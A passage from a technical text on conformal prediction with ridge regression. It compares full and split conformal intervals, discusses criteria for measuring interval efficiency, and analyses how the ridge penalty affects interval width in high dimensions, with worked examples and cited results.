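We can check the upper end in the first row by adding the point (1, 3.67) to the data and refitting. The slope becomes 2.33. The test point and the training point at x = −1 both have a residual of 1.33, the largest of the five. With any higher label, the test point alone would have the largest residual, and the upper version would exclude that label.

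All four intervals have the same guarantee of at least 60% coverage, provided the penalty is fixed before anyone sees the data. The last one ignores the input and returns the range of the training labels, which is a valid prediction interval for any exchangeable numbers. The slightly penalised fit gives the narrowest interval because the penalty reduces the largest residual from 1.2 to 1. With a = 10, the line is too flat to fit the outer points, and their residuals of ±2.8 more than double the width.

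The third threshold is 1.00 in every row because its training point has the same input as the test point. Equal inputs give gᵢ = g, so the two factors cancel and the threshold is ŷ + rᵢ = yᵢ, the training point's own label, whatever the penalty.

The absolute-residual version gives the same 60% interval in all four rows because each data point has a mirror image with the opposite input and label. With less regular data, the two versions usually differ.

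### Small residuals and large leverage

With a small penalty, the fit follows the training labels closely, so the residuals understate the errors on new data. The factor (1 + g)/(1 + gᵢ) makes up for this.

In a regression with five variables, 100 observations and no penalty, g is about 0.05 for a typical test input, and the gᵢ average out close to zero. Fitting five coefficients reduces the variance of the training residuals to 1 − d/n = 0.95 times the noise variance, so the residuals are about 2.5% smaller than the noise. Multiplying them by 1 + g = 1.05 gives an interval about 2.4% wider than noise alone would require, almost the same as the Bayesian interval, which has the factor √(1 + g). One factor of √(1 + g) undoes the shrinkage of the residuals, and the other accounts for the uncertainty about the coefficients at the test input.

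The correction still works when the model fits the training data almost perfectly. Suppose the labels are still −5, −1, 1 and 5, but each training observation has its own feature, equal to 1 for that observation and 0 for the others. The test input has only a fifth feature, which never occurs in training. With a penalty of 0.01, the residuals are about 1% of the labels, and the largest is 0.0495. A margin based on the training residuals would therefore put the new label within 0.05 of the prediction, which is 0. But the leverage term is g = 1/a = 100, so the conformal formula multiplies the residuals by 101. The thresholds are exactly −5, −1, 1 and 5, and the 60% interval is [−5, 5]. The same happens for every positive penalty, because each residual is yᵢa/(1 + a) and the factor is (1 + a)/a. The training data contain no information about the fifth feature, so the range of the labels is a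 reasonable answer.

This cancellation is typical when there are more variables than observations. As the penalty a falls towards zero, the training residuals shrink in proportion to a, while g grows in proportion to 1/a if part of the test input lies outside the space spanned by the training inputs. Their product approaches a finite limit, so a tiny penalty need not make the interval tiny or huge. Rounding errors can matter, however, because the computation multiplies a very small number by a very large one.

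### One width for every input

Split conformal ridge regression returns ŷ ± q with the same q at every test input, because neither the fit nor the calibration scores depend on the test input. If we fit the slope to the two outer points of the example, without a penalty, and calibrate on the two inner ones, the slope is 2.5, both calibration residuals have size 1.5, and the 60% interval is 3 wide. If we instead fit to the inner points and calibrate on the outer ones, the slope is 1 and the interval is 6 wide.

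| Test input x | Leverage term g | Width, full conformal (signed) | Width, split (fitted to outer points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.67 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6.11 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 13.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | infinite | 3.00 |

Full conformal intervals widen with distance from the training inputs because an error in the slope changes the prediction more there. Both methods are valid because they guarantee coverage only on average over test inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs, where an input of 5 would be rare. The wide interval is more useful to someone who needs a prediction at x = 5, since it shows how uncertain that prediction is.

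The widening depends only on where the test input lies relative to the training inputs. The leverage term does not account for noise that varies with the input, such as labels that are noisier on wet mornings than on dry ones. As n grows with d fixed, g and the gᵢ approach zero for ordinary inputs, so full conformal ridge regression intervals also become nearly the same width everywhere.

Full conformal prediction also has the advantage of using all the data for both fitting and scoring. Ohn and Park (2025), in *Fast full conformal prediction for multiple test points*, measured the benefit using *kernel ridge regression*, which replaces the inner products between inputs with a similarity function and can therefore fit curves. They drew 200 training points and 100 test points from each of three sources and repeated this 50 times. The simulated data followed a linear model with 20 variables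 and Gaussian noise. The real data were crime rates in US communities, with 99 variables, and the logarithm of the feedback that blog posts received, with 280. The mean widths at the 90% level were:

| Data | Full, absolute residuals | Full, signed residuals | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated linear model | 3.46 | 3.53 | 3.73 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.387 | 0.440 | 0.493 |
| BlogFeedback | 2.08 | 2.77 | 3.52 |

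Coverage was between 89.5% and 90.7% in all nine cases. On the simulated data, where the assumptions of the Gaussian linear model were true, its classical interval had a width of 3.43, barely narrower than the interval from full conformal prediction with absolute residuals. Splitting made the intervals 8% wider on the simulated data and 69% wider on the blog data. The choice of model also matters, since a random forest with split conformal prediction had a width of 2.78 on the blog data, about the same as the full method with signed residuals.

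The signed version's intervals were 33% wider than the absolute version's on the blog data. Skewed errors are a likely reason, since the signed version allows a miss rate of ε/2 on each side, while the absolute version can have most of its misses in the long tail. For example, if the errors follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile is 2.94 wide, while the 90% interval centred on the mean is 2.61 wide.

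### Many test points and other models

The matrix M does not depend on the test input, so one inversion is enough for all test inputs. With d input variables, each test input then requires about d² operations for a matrix–vector product, about nd more to compute the gᵢ, and a sort.

Kernel ridge regression involves an n × n matrix instead, and inverting it takes about n³ operations. Adding a test point changes the matrix, so a direct implementation inverts a new one for each of the m test points, which takes O(n³m) operations in total. Ohn and Park use the standard block inversion formula to compute each enlarged inverse from the inverse for the training data alone, which reduces the total to O(n³ + n²m). With 200 training points and 1,000 test points, that is about 48 million operations instead of 8 billion, ignoring constant factors. In their simulation, computing 100 intervals took 0.14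 seconds with absolute residuals and 0.08 seconds with signed ones. Split conformal prediction with the same model took 0.002 seconds, but the other two methods are fast enough that speed is rarely a reason to choose it at this sample size.

The derivation relied on predictions being linear in the labels, which also holds for least squares with any fixed transformation of the inputs, such as splines, and for nearest-neighbour averages. The lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares, is harder because its set of non-zero coefficients can change with the candidate label. Lei and colleagues still considered efficient full conformal prediction for such estimators an open problem in early 2017. Later that year, *Fast Exact Conformalization of Lasso using Piecewise Linear Homotopy* showed that lasso residuals are piecewise linear in the candidate label,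 and found the exact end points of the prediction set by following the pieces from a single fit.

For most other models there is no exact shortcut. Tailor and colleagues approximate a trained neural network by a linear function of its parameters, which gives residuals of the form A + By, so they can use the ridge regression algorithms. Their intervals were often narrower than split conformal ones on standard benchmarks, but the approximation loses the exact coverage guarantee, and coverage reached the target in most but not all cases. Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS*, keep the ridge penalty but replace the squared error with other losses, such as ones less sensitive to outliers, for which they know of no exact formula. They fit one model and bound how far each score could move in a refit. The resulting set contains the full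 conformal set, so it keeps the coverage guarantee but is somewhat wider.

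## Measuring efficiency: width at one level and mean width across levels

The comparison of full and split conformal ridge regression used only interval widths at the 90% level. The ranking could have been different at another level, and a conformal method gives intervals for every level from the same scores. Anyone who compares two nonconformity measures therefore has to decide which levels to consider and how much weight to give each.

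### The efficiency curve

Gammerman and Vovk measure efficiency by the mean width of the prediction intervals over all test points, and plot this mean against the confidence level to get the *efficiency curve*. The curve never falls as the confidence level rises, because the prediction sets are nested.

For split conformal prediction with absolute residuals, the efficiency curve is a step function. With n calibration points, the width is twice the k-th smallest residual at confidence levels above (k − 1)/(n + 1) and up to k/(n + 1), for k = 1, …, n. Above n/(n + 1), the width is infinite. In full conformal prediction, each test input has its own step function, and the efficiency curve is the average of these functions.

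One infinite interval among 1,000 inputs makes that average infinite, and the signed 60% interval in the four-point example was infinite at x = 5. The median width avoids this but doesn't show how wide the widest intervals are. It also matters whether "width" means the total length of the prediction set or the length of its convex hull. Gammerman and Vovk use the hull, while the identities below hold for the total length.

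### Comparing widths at equal coverage

Intervals may be narrow because they miss the true value too often, as the Bayesian ridge intervals did with the wrong penalty. Gammerman and Vovk therefore draw two graphs for each method. One plots the error rate against the confidence level, and the other plots the width against it. The width graph is useful only if the first graph shows that the method achieves its stated error rates.

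Even a small shortfall in coverage can distort a comparison of widths. If the errors are Gaussian, a method that covers 88% instead of 90% has intervals 5.5% narrower, which is enough to reverse many published comparisons.

Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, argues that coverage need not be reported, since any deviation from 1 − ε comes from chance or a programming error. This is right for exact conformal methods with few ties, but not for approximations to them or for Bayesian intervals. Chance also changes the width along with the coverage. With 99 calibration points and a 90% level, the coverage of split conformal prediction follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. A calibration set that gives coverage one standard deviation above the average, or 93%, produces intervals about 10% wider than a set that gives 90%, again for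 Gaussian errors. That is more than the 8% by which splitting widened the intervals on Ohn and Park's simulated data.

Repeating the comparison over many random divisions of the data, or using a large calibration set, makes the result depend less on chance. Boman does both, with 100 divisions and at least 10,000 calibration points, which reduces the standard deviation of the coverage to 0.3 percentage points. *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2023) gives another way, which is to estimate the expected width with an error margin. For a standard dataset on abalones, the estimate was 2.19, the same as the average over repeated simulations, with an error range of 1.87 to 2.71.

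### One number for the whole curve

The obvious way to turn the curve into one number is to take the area under it. This area has a second meaning. Fix the training data and the test input, and write |C| for the total length of the prediction set at error rate ε. A label y belongs to the set when p(y) > ε, so

|C| = ∫ 1{p(y) > ε} dy,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Now integrate over ε from 0 to 1. The integrand is never negative, so the order of integration can change:

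∫₀¹ |C| dε = ∫ ( ∫₀¹ 1{p(y) > ε} dε ) dy = ∫ p(y) dy.

The inner integral is the length of the range of ε below p(y), which is p(y). So the width integrated over all error rates equals the area under the p-value function.

Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) prove this for classification in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, with a sum over the finitely many labels replacing the integral over y. They call the sum of p-values over labels, averaged over the test points, the *S criterion*, and the average number of labels in the prediction set at a chosen ε the *N criterion*. Smaller values are better for both. In regression, the mean width at one level corresponds to the N criterion. Boman proposes the area under the curve of mean set size against error rate as a new measure, but by this identity it is the S criterion in another form.

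The regression version has a difficulty that classification does not. Since p(y) never falls below 1/(n + 1), the area under it over the whole real line is infinite. The natural repair is to start the integral at 1/(n + 1):

∫ |C| dε (from 1/(n + 1) to 1) = ∫ (p(y) − 1/(n + 1)) dy.

Dividing by n/(n + 1), the length of the range that remains, gives the *level-averaged width*. The difference p(y) − 1/(n + 1) is the number of training observations that count towards p(y), divided by n + 1. If Lᵢ is the total length of the set of labels y for which observation i counts, then

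level-averaged width = (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n.

For split conformal prediction with absolute residuals, calibration point i counts toward the p-value of y when |y − ŷ| is at most its residual Rᵢ. These y form an interval of length 2Rᵢ, so the level-averaged width is twice the mean absolute calibration residual. The staircase of width against level has the same average, since it has n equally long steps at heights 2R₁, …, 2Rₙ.

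For full conformal ridge regression with absolute residuals, the end points from the last section give Lᵢ = 2(1 + g)|rᵢ|/(1 − gᵢ²) if every |gᵢ| < 1. In the four-point example with no penalty and x = 1, the two outer points have L = 1.375 and the two inner ones have L = 2.667, so the level-averaged width is 2.02. If some |gᵢ| exceeds 1, that observation counts for every candidate label outside a gap, and the average over all these levels is infinite.

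The split formula implies that the level-averaged width, when also averaged over calibration sets, is twice the expected absolute error of the point predictor, whatever the size of the calibration set. Ranking predictors by it is therefore the same as ranking them by mean absolute error, which can be computed without conformal prediction. The level-averaged width also puts most of its weight on levels that few people use. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, it equals 1.60σ, the width of an interval with 57.5% confidence, while the 90% interval is 3.29σ wide.

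### When two curves cross

Suppose we have two predictors and nine calibration points. Predictor A has eight residuals of size 1 and one of size 7. Predictor B has nine residuals of size 2.

| Confidence level | Width, A | Width, B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 14 | 4 |
| Average over all levels up to 90% | 3.33 | 4.00 |

At 80% the interval depends on the eighth-smallest residual, and at 90% on the largest. A is better on average because one large residual hardly affects a mean of nine. But B is better for someone who needs 90% intervals, because its intervals at that level are less than a third as wide as A's. The example is extreme because it has so few points, but the same thing happens in large samples when one predictor is usually very accurate and occasionally far off.

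The ranking also depends on which levels we average over. If we average only over levels from 50% to 90%, A scores 5 and B scores 4, and the ranking reverses. Boman integrates only over error rates between 0.001 and the classifier's own error rate, because users will rarely accept more errors than the classifier makes without prediction sets. A regression model has no such error rate, so the range is a matter of judgement.

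The mean can also cover all the levels but weight them unequally. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2018), in *From conformal to probabilistic prediction*, show that replacing each p-value by an increasing function φ(p) gives the prediction set at error rate ε the weight φ′(ε). If φ is the logarithm, the weight is 1/ε, which emphasises high confidence. In the example, the top step of the staircase then gets 30% of the total weight instead of 11%, and the averages are 5.61 for A and 4 for B.

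Mean width across levels is useful when the user has not chosen a level, or when the width curve of one nonconformity measure lies below the other's at every level. If the curves cross and the user knows the level, the width at that level is the better guide.

### Criteria under which the true probabilities come out best

Some plausible alternatives to mean width and the sum of p-values favour bad scores. Vovk and colleagues examine ten criteria for classification in the idealised case of unlimited data, where the true probability of each label given the input is known. They call a criterion *probabilistic* if ranking labels by this probability is always optimal under it. The S and N criteria are probabilistic, and so are two variants that leave out the true label.

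The other six criteria fail when there are more than two labels. One of them is the share of prediction sets with more than one label. Suppose an input has three possible labels with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and ε is 0.2. A score based on the probabilities always excludes the least likely label and returns the other two. A cruder score, which treats the two less likely labels as equally bad and breaks ties at random, returns all three labels 60% of the time and only the most likely one 40% of the time. The cruder score does better on this criterion, 60% against 100%, although it does not distinguish the label with probability 0.3 from the one with probability 0.2. It does worse on the N criterion, with 2.2 labels on average against 2.

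The proof for the N criterion uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, and the idea carries over to regression. Including a short stretch of labels around y increases the width in proportion to the stretch's length, and the coverage in proportion to that length times the density of y given x. The prediction sets that reach 90% coverage with the least total length therefore contain the labels with the highest density, with the same cut-off at every input.

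The same ordering of labels is best at every level, so the efficiency curve of this ideal score never rises above any other curve. If two curves cross, as those of A and B do, neither belongs to the ideal score.

A less welcome consequence of the common cut-off is that coverage can be lower where outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose half of all mornings are dry, with driving times spread evenly over a range of 10 minutes, and half are wet, with times spread evenly over 40 minutes. Intervals with 90% coverage in each kind of weather are 9 and 36 minutes wide, or 22.5 on average. If the phone covers all the dry mornings and only 80% of the wet ones, the widths are 10 and 32 minutes, and the average falls to 21. Marginal coverage is 90% in both cases. Mean width is smaller when all the errors fall on wet mornings because each percentage point of coverage adds more width on wet mornings than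 on dry ones.

### Narrower on average, with empty intervals

Mean width can also fall without any improvement in prediction. Suppose a predictor's absolute residuals are spread evenly between 1.9 and 2.1. The 90% interval is ŷ ± 2.08, with a width of 4.16. If we instead return ŷ ± 2.1 with probability 0.9, chosen at random, and an empty set otherwise, coverage is still 90% because the wider interval always contains the label. The mean width falls by 9%, to 0.9 × 4.2 = 3.78, but one user in ten gets an empty set, which tells them nothing about the label.

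Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, call this the *Prejudicial Trick* and present it as a warning. In their example, records show that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor, Alice, tells every patient "zero to four years". Another, Bob, tells a random three quarters of his patients "zero to five years" and the rest "zero". Both are right 60% of the time, but Bob's mean width is 3.75 years and Alice's is 4.

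Let G(u) be the mean width at coverage u. To reach coverage u, the trick returns the interval for a higher coverage v with probability u/v and an empty set otherwise, so its mean width is (u/v)G(v). This is smaller than G(u) when G(v)/v < G(u)/u, meaning that width per unit of coverage is lower at the higher level. In the example, G(u)/u falls from 4.62 at 90% coverage to 4.20 at 100%. Min and colleagues prove that the trick always increases the mean width when the residuals are Gaussian and centred at zero. For instance, returning 95% intervals with probability 0.90/0.95 gives 90% coverage with a mean width of 3.71σ, compared with 3.29σ for the ordinary 90% interval.

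They tested the trick on ten regression datasets with a neural network at the 90% level, leaving 5% of the intervals empty. Coverage stayed between 89% and 91%. Mean width fell on nine of the ten datasets, by at most 5%, which is the largest reduction the trick can achieve with 5% of the intervals empty.

Min and colleagues added a constant bias to the model to imitate a misspecified one, so the experiment is less alarming than it sounds. On medical spending data with a bias of 20, the ordinary intervals were about 42 wide, and the bias accounted for 40 of that. Nearly all the residuals had almost the same size, as in the example above, and anyone who looked at them would have subtracted their mean.

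The proof for the N criterion allows a method to exclude labels at random, so it also covers the trick. No such method can give smaller prediction sets on average than the ideal score, so if the trick shortens the intervals, the nonconformity measure can be improved. In the example, the interval ŷ ± 2.08 includes a stretch 3.8 wide in the middle where no label ever falls. Two bands, each 0.2 wide, would contain every label.

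Boman is less concerned about empty sets, arguing that they become rare at small error rates and so do no harm to mean size as a measure. A valid method can indeed return an empty set with probability at most ε, since an empty set is always wrong. But in the example, 10% of empty sets is enough for a 9% gain, and differences of that size often decide which of two methods looks better.

Measuring conditional coverage does not reveal the trick, because the random choice does not depend on the input. On bike rental data, the lowest coverage among groups formed by month rose from 82.6% to 85.7%, because the non-empty intervals were wider. Most of the alternative criteria do not reveal it either. On an image classification task with 1,000 labels, Min and colleagues found that the trick improved seven of Vovk and colleagues' ten criteria, including N.

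The three criteria that got worse, including S, all add up p-values over many labels. With the ResNet-50 network, for example, the average set size fell from 302 to 290 while the sum of p-values rose from 213 to 239. The two measures moved in opposite directions because the S criterion includes levels above 95% and the N criterion at 90% does not. The trick leaves 5% of its sets empty, so it can cover at most 95% of the true labels. At levels above 95%, its other sets contain all 1,000 labels and coverage still falls short. The trick replaces each p-value p with 0.05 + 0.95p in 95% of cases and with 0 in the rest, which turns a sum of 212.8 into 239.5, almost exactly the reported 239.

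In regression this protection depends on the range of levels. In the example above, the intervals with 10% empty sets are infinite above 90% confidence. If we average over all the levels at which the ordinary method is finite, the trick gives a larger mean width than the ordinary method. Over the levels up to 90%, it gives a smaller one, 3.60 against 3.98.

Min and colleagues also propose a check called *interval stability*, which is the variance of the interval's width over repeated runs on the same input with the same calibration data, averaged over inputs. Ordinary split conformal prediction scores 0 because it gives the same interval each time. The randomised intervals in the example score 0.9 × 0.1 × 4.2² = 1.59.

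A method that uses no trick can still have a non-zero value, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. Localised conformal prediction, which divides each residual by an estimate of the local noise level, scored 1.41 on data about blog posts, more than the trick's 1.23, because the estimate changed from one training run to the next. A trick can also have a value of 0. For example, the phone could return an empty set whenever the departure time in seconds ends in 7. The same departure would always get the same interval, so the variance would be 0, but the mean width would be just as misleading.

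### Charging for misses

Another approach is to make an interval pay for the labels that it misses. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, analyse the *interval score*, which Winkler introduced in 1972. For an interval [l, u] and an observed label y, the score is

(u − l) + (2/ε) × (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is 0 if the interval contains y. Smaller is better. At the 90% level, a miss by one unit costs as much as 20 units of width.

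The interval score penalizes empty intervals. In the example with residuals between 1.9 and 2.1, the ordinary interval misses 10% of the labels by 0.01 on average, which adds 0.02 to its width and gives a score of 4.18. If we replace each empty set with the single point ŷ, those intervals miss by 2 on average, and the score is 3.78 + 4 = 7.78. The departure-time version also scores 7.78, so the penalty applies whether or not the method is random. Several large forecasting competitions have used the interval score or a scaled version of it, and *CREDO* (2026), which introduces a new conformal regression method, reports a score of this kind alongside coverage.

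However, minimizing the expected interval score can give a different interval from minimizing mean width. The expected score is smallest for the interval between the ε/2 and 1 − ε/2 quantiles, which leaves out equal probability on each side. For a skewed distribution, this is not the shortest interval. If the label is exponential with mean 1, the shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.30, while the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles is 2.94 wide. The wider interval has the better expected score, 3.97 against 4.30. For a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the two intervals are the same.

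Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for several broad classes of distributions, no penalty always ranks the shortest interval best. These include classes that contain distributions with gaps on both sides of the shortest interval, along with their shifted, rescaled and mixed versions. They leave open whether such a penalty exists for densities that are positive everywhere, such as mixtures of Gaussians. For the classes covered by the proof, no average of penalties over test points can replace first checking that the methods have the same coverage and then comparing their widths.

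## How the ridge penalty changes interval width

In the four-point example, a penalty of 1 made the interval slightly narrower, and a penalty of 10 more than doubled its width. Both effects also occur in larger samples. Conformal intervals widen when the coefficients are noisy and when the penalty shrinks them too far. How much a penalty can help depends mostly on the number of features per observation.

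### Five features and 100 observations

Gammerman and Vovk compared full conformal and Bayesian ridge intervals on the artificial data of Melluish and colleagues, which have five coefficients, 100 training points and noise of variance 1. They set the penalty to 1 (the correct value), 1,000 and 10,000. A Bayesian who uses a penalty of 10,000 assumes coefficients about 1% of their true size.

With a = 1, the two methods' intervals appear from the graphs to have the same mean width at every confidence level. With larger penalties, the conformal intervals widened and the coverage of the Bayesian intervals fell, reaching the 15% mentioned earlier for 90% intervals at a = 10,000.

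The table gives rough estimates of the size of these effects, treating the errors as Gaussian. X'X is about 3,333 times the identity matrix, so ridge regression multiplies each coefficient by about 3,333/(3,333 + a), and the rest of the signal w·x goes into the prediction error. Each input has variance 33.3, so w·x has a variance of about 5 × 33.3 = 167. If three quarters of the signal is lost, the error has variance 0.75² × 167 = 94, plus 1 from the noise.

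| Penalty a | Share of coefficients kept | Standard deviation of error | 90% conformal width | 90% Bayesian width | Bayesian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 10 | 3.4 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 9.7 | 32 | 3.3 | 13% |

The Bayesian intervals become slightly narrower as the ridge penalty a rises, because the leverage term falls. The estimate of 13% is a little below the reported 15% because it uses the average squared length of 5 for every weight vector. Shorter vectors lose less signal, and averaging over the random lengths raises the estimate to about 16%.

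Conformal intervals change with the penalty because the signal lost to the penalty shows up in the training residuals as well as in the test error. If the fitted slopes are a quarter of what they should be, the model misses both the training and test labels by about 10 units, and the interval is built from those training errors. As the penalty grows without bound, every prediction goes to zero, the residuals become the labels themselves, and the 90% interval levels off at a width of about 43 at every input. A penalty of 10,000 gets three quarters of the way to this limit.

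The experiment can't show a benefit from the penalty because estimating the five coefficients adds only about 2.5% to the width, and no penalty can remove much of that when the signal is so strong. By the same calculation, any penalty from 0 to about 90 gives a width within 5% of the best.

### When the number of features grows with the sample

In classical large-sample theory, the number of features d stays fixed while n grows, and the estimated coefficients converge to their true values. *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* (Gibbs and Candès, 2025) instead lets d grow in proportion to n, so that d/n approaches a constant γ that may exceed 1.

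In this setting, each input is xᵢ = ρᵢWᵢ, where the entries of Wᵢ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and ρᵢ is a random positive scale. The labels follow a linear model with independent noise ξᵢ. With d features, each true coefficient is of order 1/√d, so the total signal stays the same as features are added. The penalty per observation λ is fixed. The distance ‖ŵ − w‖ between the estimated and true coefficients then approaches a positive constant N, so the estimates do not converge to the true values.

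A new label therefore misses its prediction by approximately

ξ + ρNZ,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The second term is Gaussian even if the inputs are not, because it adds up small errors from a great many coefficients.

This is the error of a model fitted without the test point. Full conformal prediction includes the test point in the fit, which divides its residual by 1 + g, as the formula u = (y − ŷ)/(1 + g) showed. Gibbs and Candès prove that, in their limit, g becomes a constant multiple of ρ², so the residual behaves like

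(ξ + ρNZ)/(1 + g).

Full conformal ridge regression treats every training point in the enlarged dataset the same way as the test point. The training residuals therefore follow this distribution too, and their quantile approaches that of the distribution, so coverage approaches 1 − ε conditionally on the training set. The general theorem guarantees this coverage only on average over training sets.

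The result also shows what happens if one puts the 90% quantile of the ordinary training residuals around the prediction. The training residuals have been divided by 1 + g and the test error has not, so the interval is too narrow, and the shortfall does not disappear as n grows. If the noise is Gaussian and all inputs have the same scale (ρ = 1), the coverage of this uncorrected interval is

P(|Z| ≤ z/(1 + g)).

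Even with one feature for every ten observations and λ = 0.1, g is 0.099 and coverage is 86.6% instead of 90%.

Gibbs and Candès checked the theory on simulated data with Gaussian noise, input scales uniform between 0 and 1, and λ = 0.1. For each configuration, they generated 100 training sets and measured coverage for each set on 2,000 test points. With n = 200, the coverage of full conformal intervals stayed close to 90% at every dimension they tried. The uncorrected intervals undercovered at every dimension, visibly even with only 10 or 20 features. By n = 800, the coverage of both methods varied little between training sets and was close to the theoretical values.

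### A formula for the width

With inputs of equal scale, the factor 1 + g is the same for every observation and cancels. Full conformal prediction keeps a candidate y if |y − ŷ|/(1 + g) is at most the quantile of |ξ + NZ|/(1 + g), which means that |y − ŷ| is at most the quantile of |ξ + NZ|. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the sum ξ + NZ is Gaussian with variance σ² + N². The interval at level 1 − ε therefore approaches

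ŷ ± z√(σ² + N²),

and its width is 2z√(σ² + N²). The noise contributes σ², which the penalty can't change, so the penalty acts on the width only through N².

*Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (Cong and Liu, 2026) derives the same end points for a ridge penalty combined with losses that have bounded derivatives. This excludes squared error, which the argument above covers. The paper proves the result for full conformal prediction and for the jackknife+, a version of the jackknife that also uses the predictions of the left-out models at the test input. It states the result for any symmetric noise with a single peak, but the normal quantile z is correct only if the noise is Gaussian, because otherwise ξ + NZ is not Gaussian.

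Finding the best penalty now means minimising N². Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derived the limiting squared error of ridge regression for any λ, assuming that the true coefficients are random and independent with mean zero. Let the noise have variance 1, and let v be the variance of the signal w·x. For uncorrelated inputs, their formulas can be rearranged to

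g = [√((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2λ),

N² = g + λ(1 − λv/γ)g′,

where g′ is the derivative of g with respect to λ. The best penalty is λ = γ/v. In terms of the total penalty, this is a = λn = d/v, the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of a single coefficient. That is the value the Bayesian derivation gave, although nothing here requires the coefficients to be Gaussian.

Suppose there is one feature for every two observations (γ = 0.5) and the signal and the noise both have variance 1. The 90% interval would be 3.29 wide if the coefficients were known.

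| Penalty λ | Estimation error N² | 90% conformal width | 90% Bayesian width | Coverage of uncorrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 1.000 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 58.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.604 | 4.17 | 4.34 | 65.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 75.5% |
| 2.5 | 0.604 | 4.17 | 3.53 | 84.8% |
| → ∞ | 1.000 | 4.65 | 3.29 | 90.0% |

Estimating the coefficients instead of knowing them makes the interval 41% wider without a penalty and 19% wider with the best one. The interval is equally wide with almost no penalty and with an enormous one. With almost no penalty, the estimated coefficients are right on average but noisy enough to add an error as large as the signal. An enormous penalty shrinks them all to zero, so the whole signal becomes error.

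The minimum is flat. Halving or doubling the best penalty makes the interval 1.4% wider, and an error by a factor of five makes it 6.5% wider. (In this example the cost is the same in both directions. In general it isn't.)

The last column differs greatly between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2.5, although the predictions are equally accurate. The error caused by a large penalty shows up in the training residuals, so even the uncorrected interval accounts for it, but when the penalty is small, the residuals are too small. Full conformal prediction corrects for this, so its width depends only on how accurate the predictions are.

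### How much a penalty can save

The same formulas give the widths for other numbers of features, again with signal and noise variances of 1.

| Features per observation, d/n | Width, λ → 0 | Width, best λ | Width, inputs ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.47 | 3.45 | 4.65 |
| 0.5 | 4.65 | 3.91 | 4.65 |
| 1 | infinite | 4.18 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 5.20 | 4.39 | 4.65 |

With ten observations per feature, the ridge penalty narrows the interval by about half a per cent. When the number of features d equals the number of observations n, the interval is infinitely wide without a penalty and useful with one, because the unpenalized coefficients become enormous along the directions in which the inputs vary least. With more features than observations, many sets of coefficients match the labels, and a tiny penalty gives the smallest set. The error is therefore finite again, but the intervals are still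 wider than if one had ignored the inputs.

Cong and Liu ran simulations close to this setting, with 100 training points, 50, 100 or 200 features, and a penalty that adds a second, similar term to the ridge penalty. They used two penalty sizes, one ten times the other. With the larger penalty, their 90% jackknife+ intervals had mean widths of 3.81, 4.19 and 4.41, and coverage was between 88% and 90%. The formula for the best ridge penalty gives widths of 3.91, 4.18 and 4.39. With the smaller penalty, the mean widths were 4.14, 4.73 and 4.66.

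The best penalty narrows the interval more when the signal is weak. With d/n = 0.5, it reduces the width from 4.65 to 4.47 when the signal variance is 10, and to 3.43 when the signal variance is 0.1. The second interval is almost as narrow as with known coefficients, mainly because shrinking the coefficients loses little when the signal is weak. Dobriban and Wager prove that when d is smaller than n and the signal grows without limit, the squared error of the best ridge regression approaches that of least squares, 1/(1 − γ), regardless of how the inputs are correlated.

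A penalty also reduces how much splitting the data widens the intervals. Split conformal prediction that trains on half of the data doubles the number of features per fitted observation. *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2018) calculates the effect for least squares with d/n = 0.4 and noise of −1 or 1 with equal probability. At the 95% level, the interval is about 4.7 wide with leave-one-out residuals and about 9 wide with an even split. For Gaussian noise and a signal variance of 1, the formula above gives widths of 5.06 and 8.77 without a penalty, and 4.56 and 4.89 with the best penalty. The best total penalty a = d/v doesn't depend on the number of observations, so it is the same for half of the dataset as for the whole, while the best λ is twice as large for half.

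### Conformal and Bayesian widths

When the noise variance is 1, the Bayesian interval has width 2z√(1 + g) and the conformal interval has width 2z√(1 + N²), so comparing the widths means comparing g with N². The leverage term g falls as the penalty λ rises, so g′ is negative. The formula for N² then gives N² < g when λ is below its best value γ/v, which makes the Bayesian interval wider. The Bayesian interval is narrower when λ is above γ/v, and the widths are equal when λ = γ/v. The general formula of Dobriban and Wager gives the same ordering for correlated inputs.

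*Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026), which studies a ridge regression method for forecasting time series, explains why either the conformal or the Bayesian interval can be wider. The conformal interval is computed from errors that include the bias caused by the penalty, whereas the Bayesian variance leaves that bias out.

The Bayesian interval falls short of the required coverage when the penalty is too large, but not when it is too small. In the example with d/n = 0.5, a penalty five times too small gives 91.4% coverage, slightly more than required. A penalty five times too large gives 83.6%, and coverage falls to 75.5% as the penalty grows without limit. Coverage fell much further in Gammerman and Vovk's experiment because the signal variance there was 167 times the noise variance, so losing the same share of the signal reduced coverage more.

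### One penalty for every confidence level

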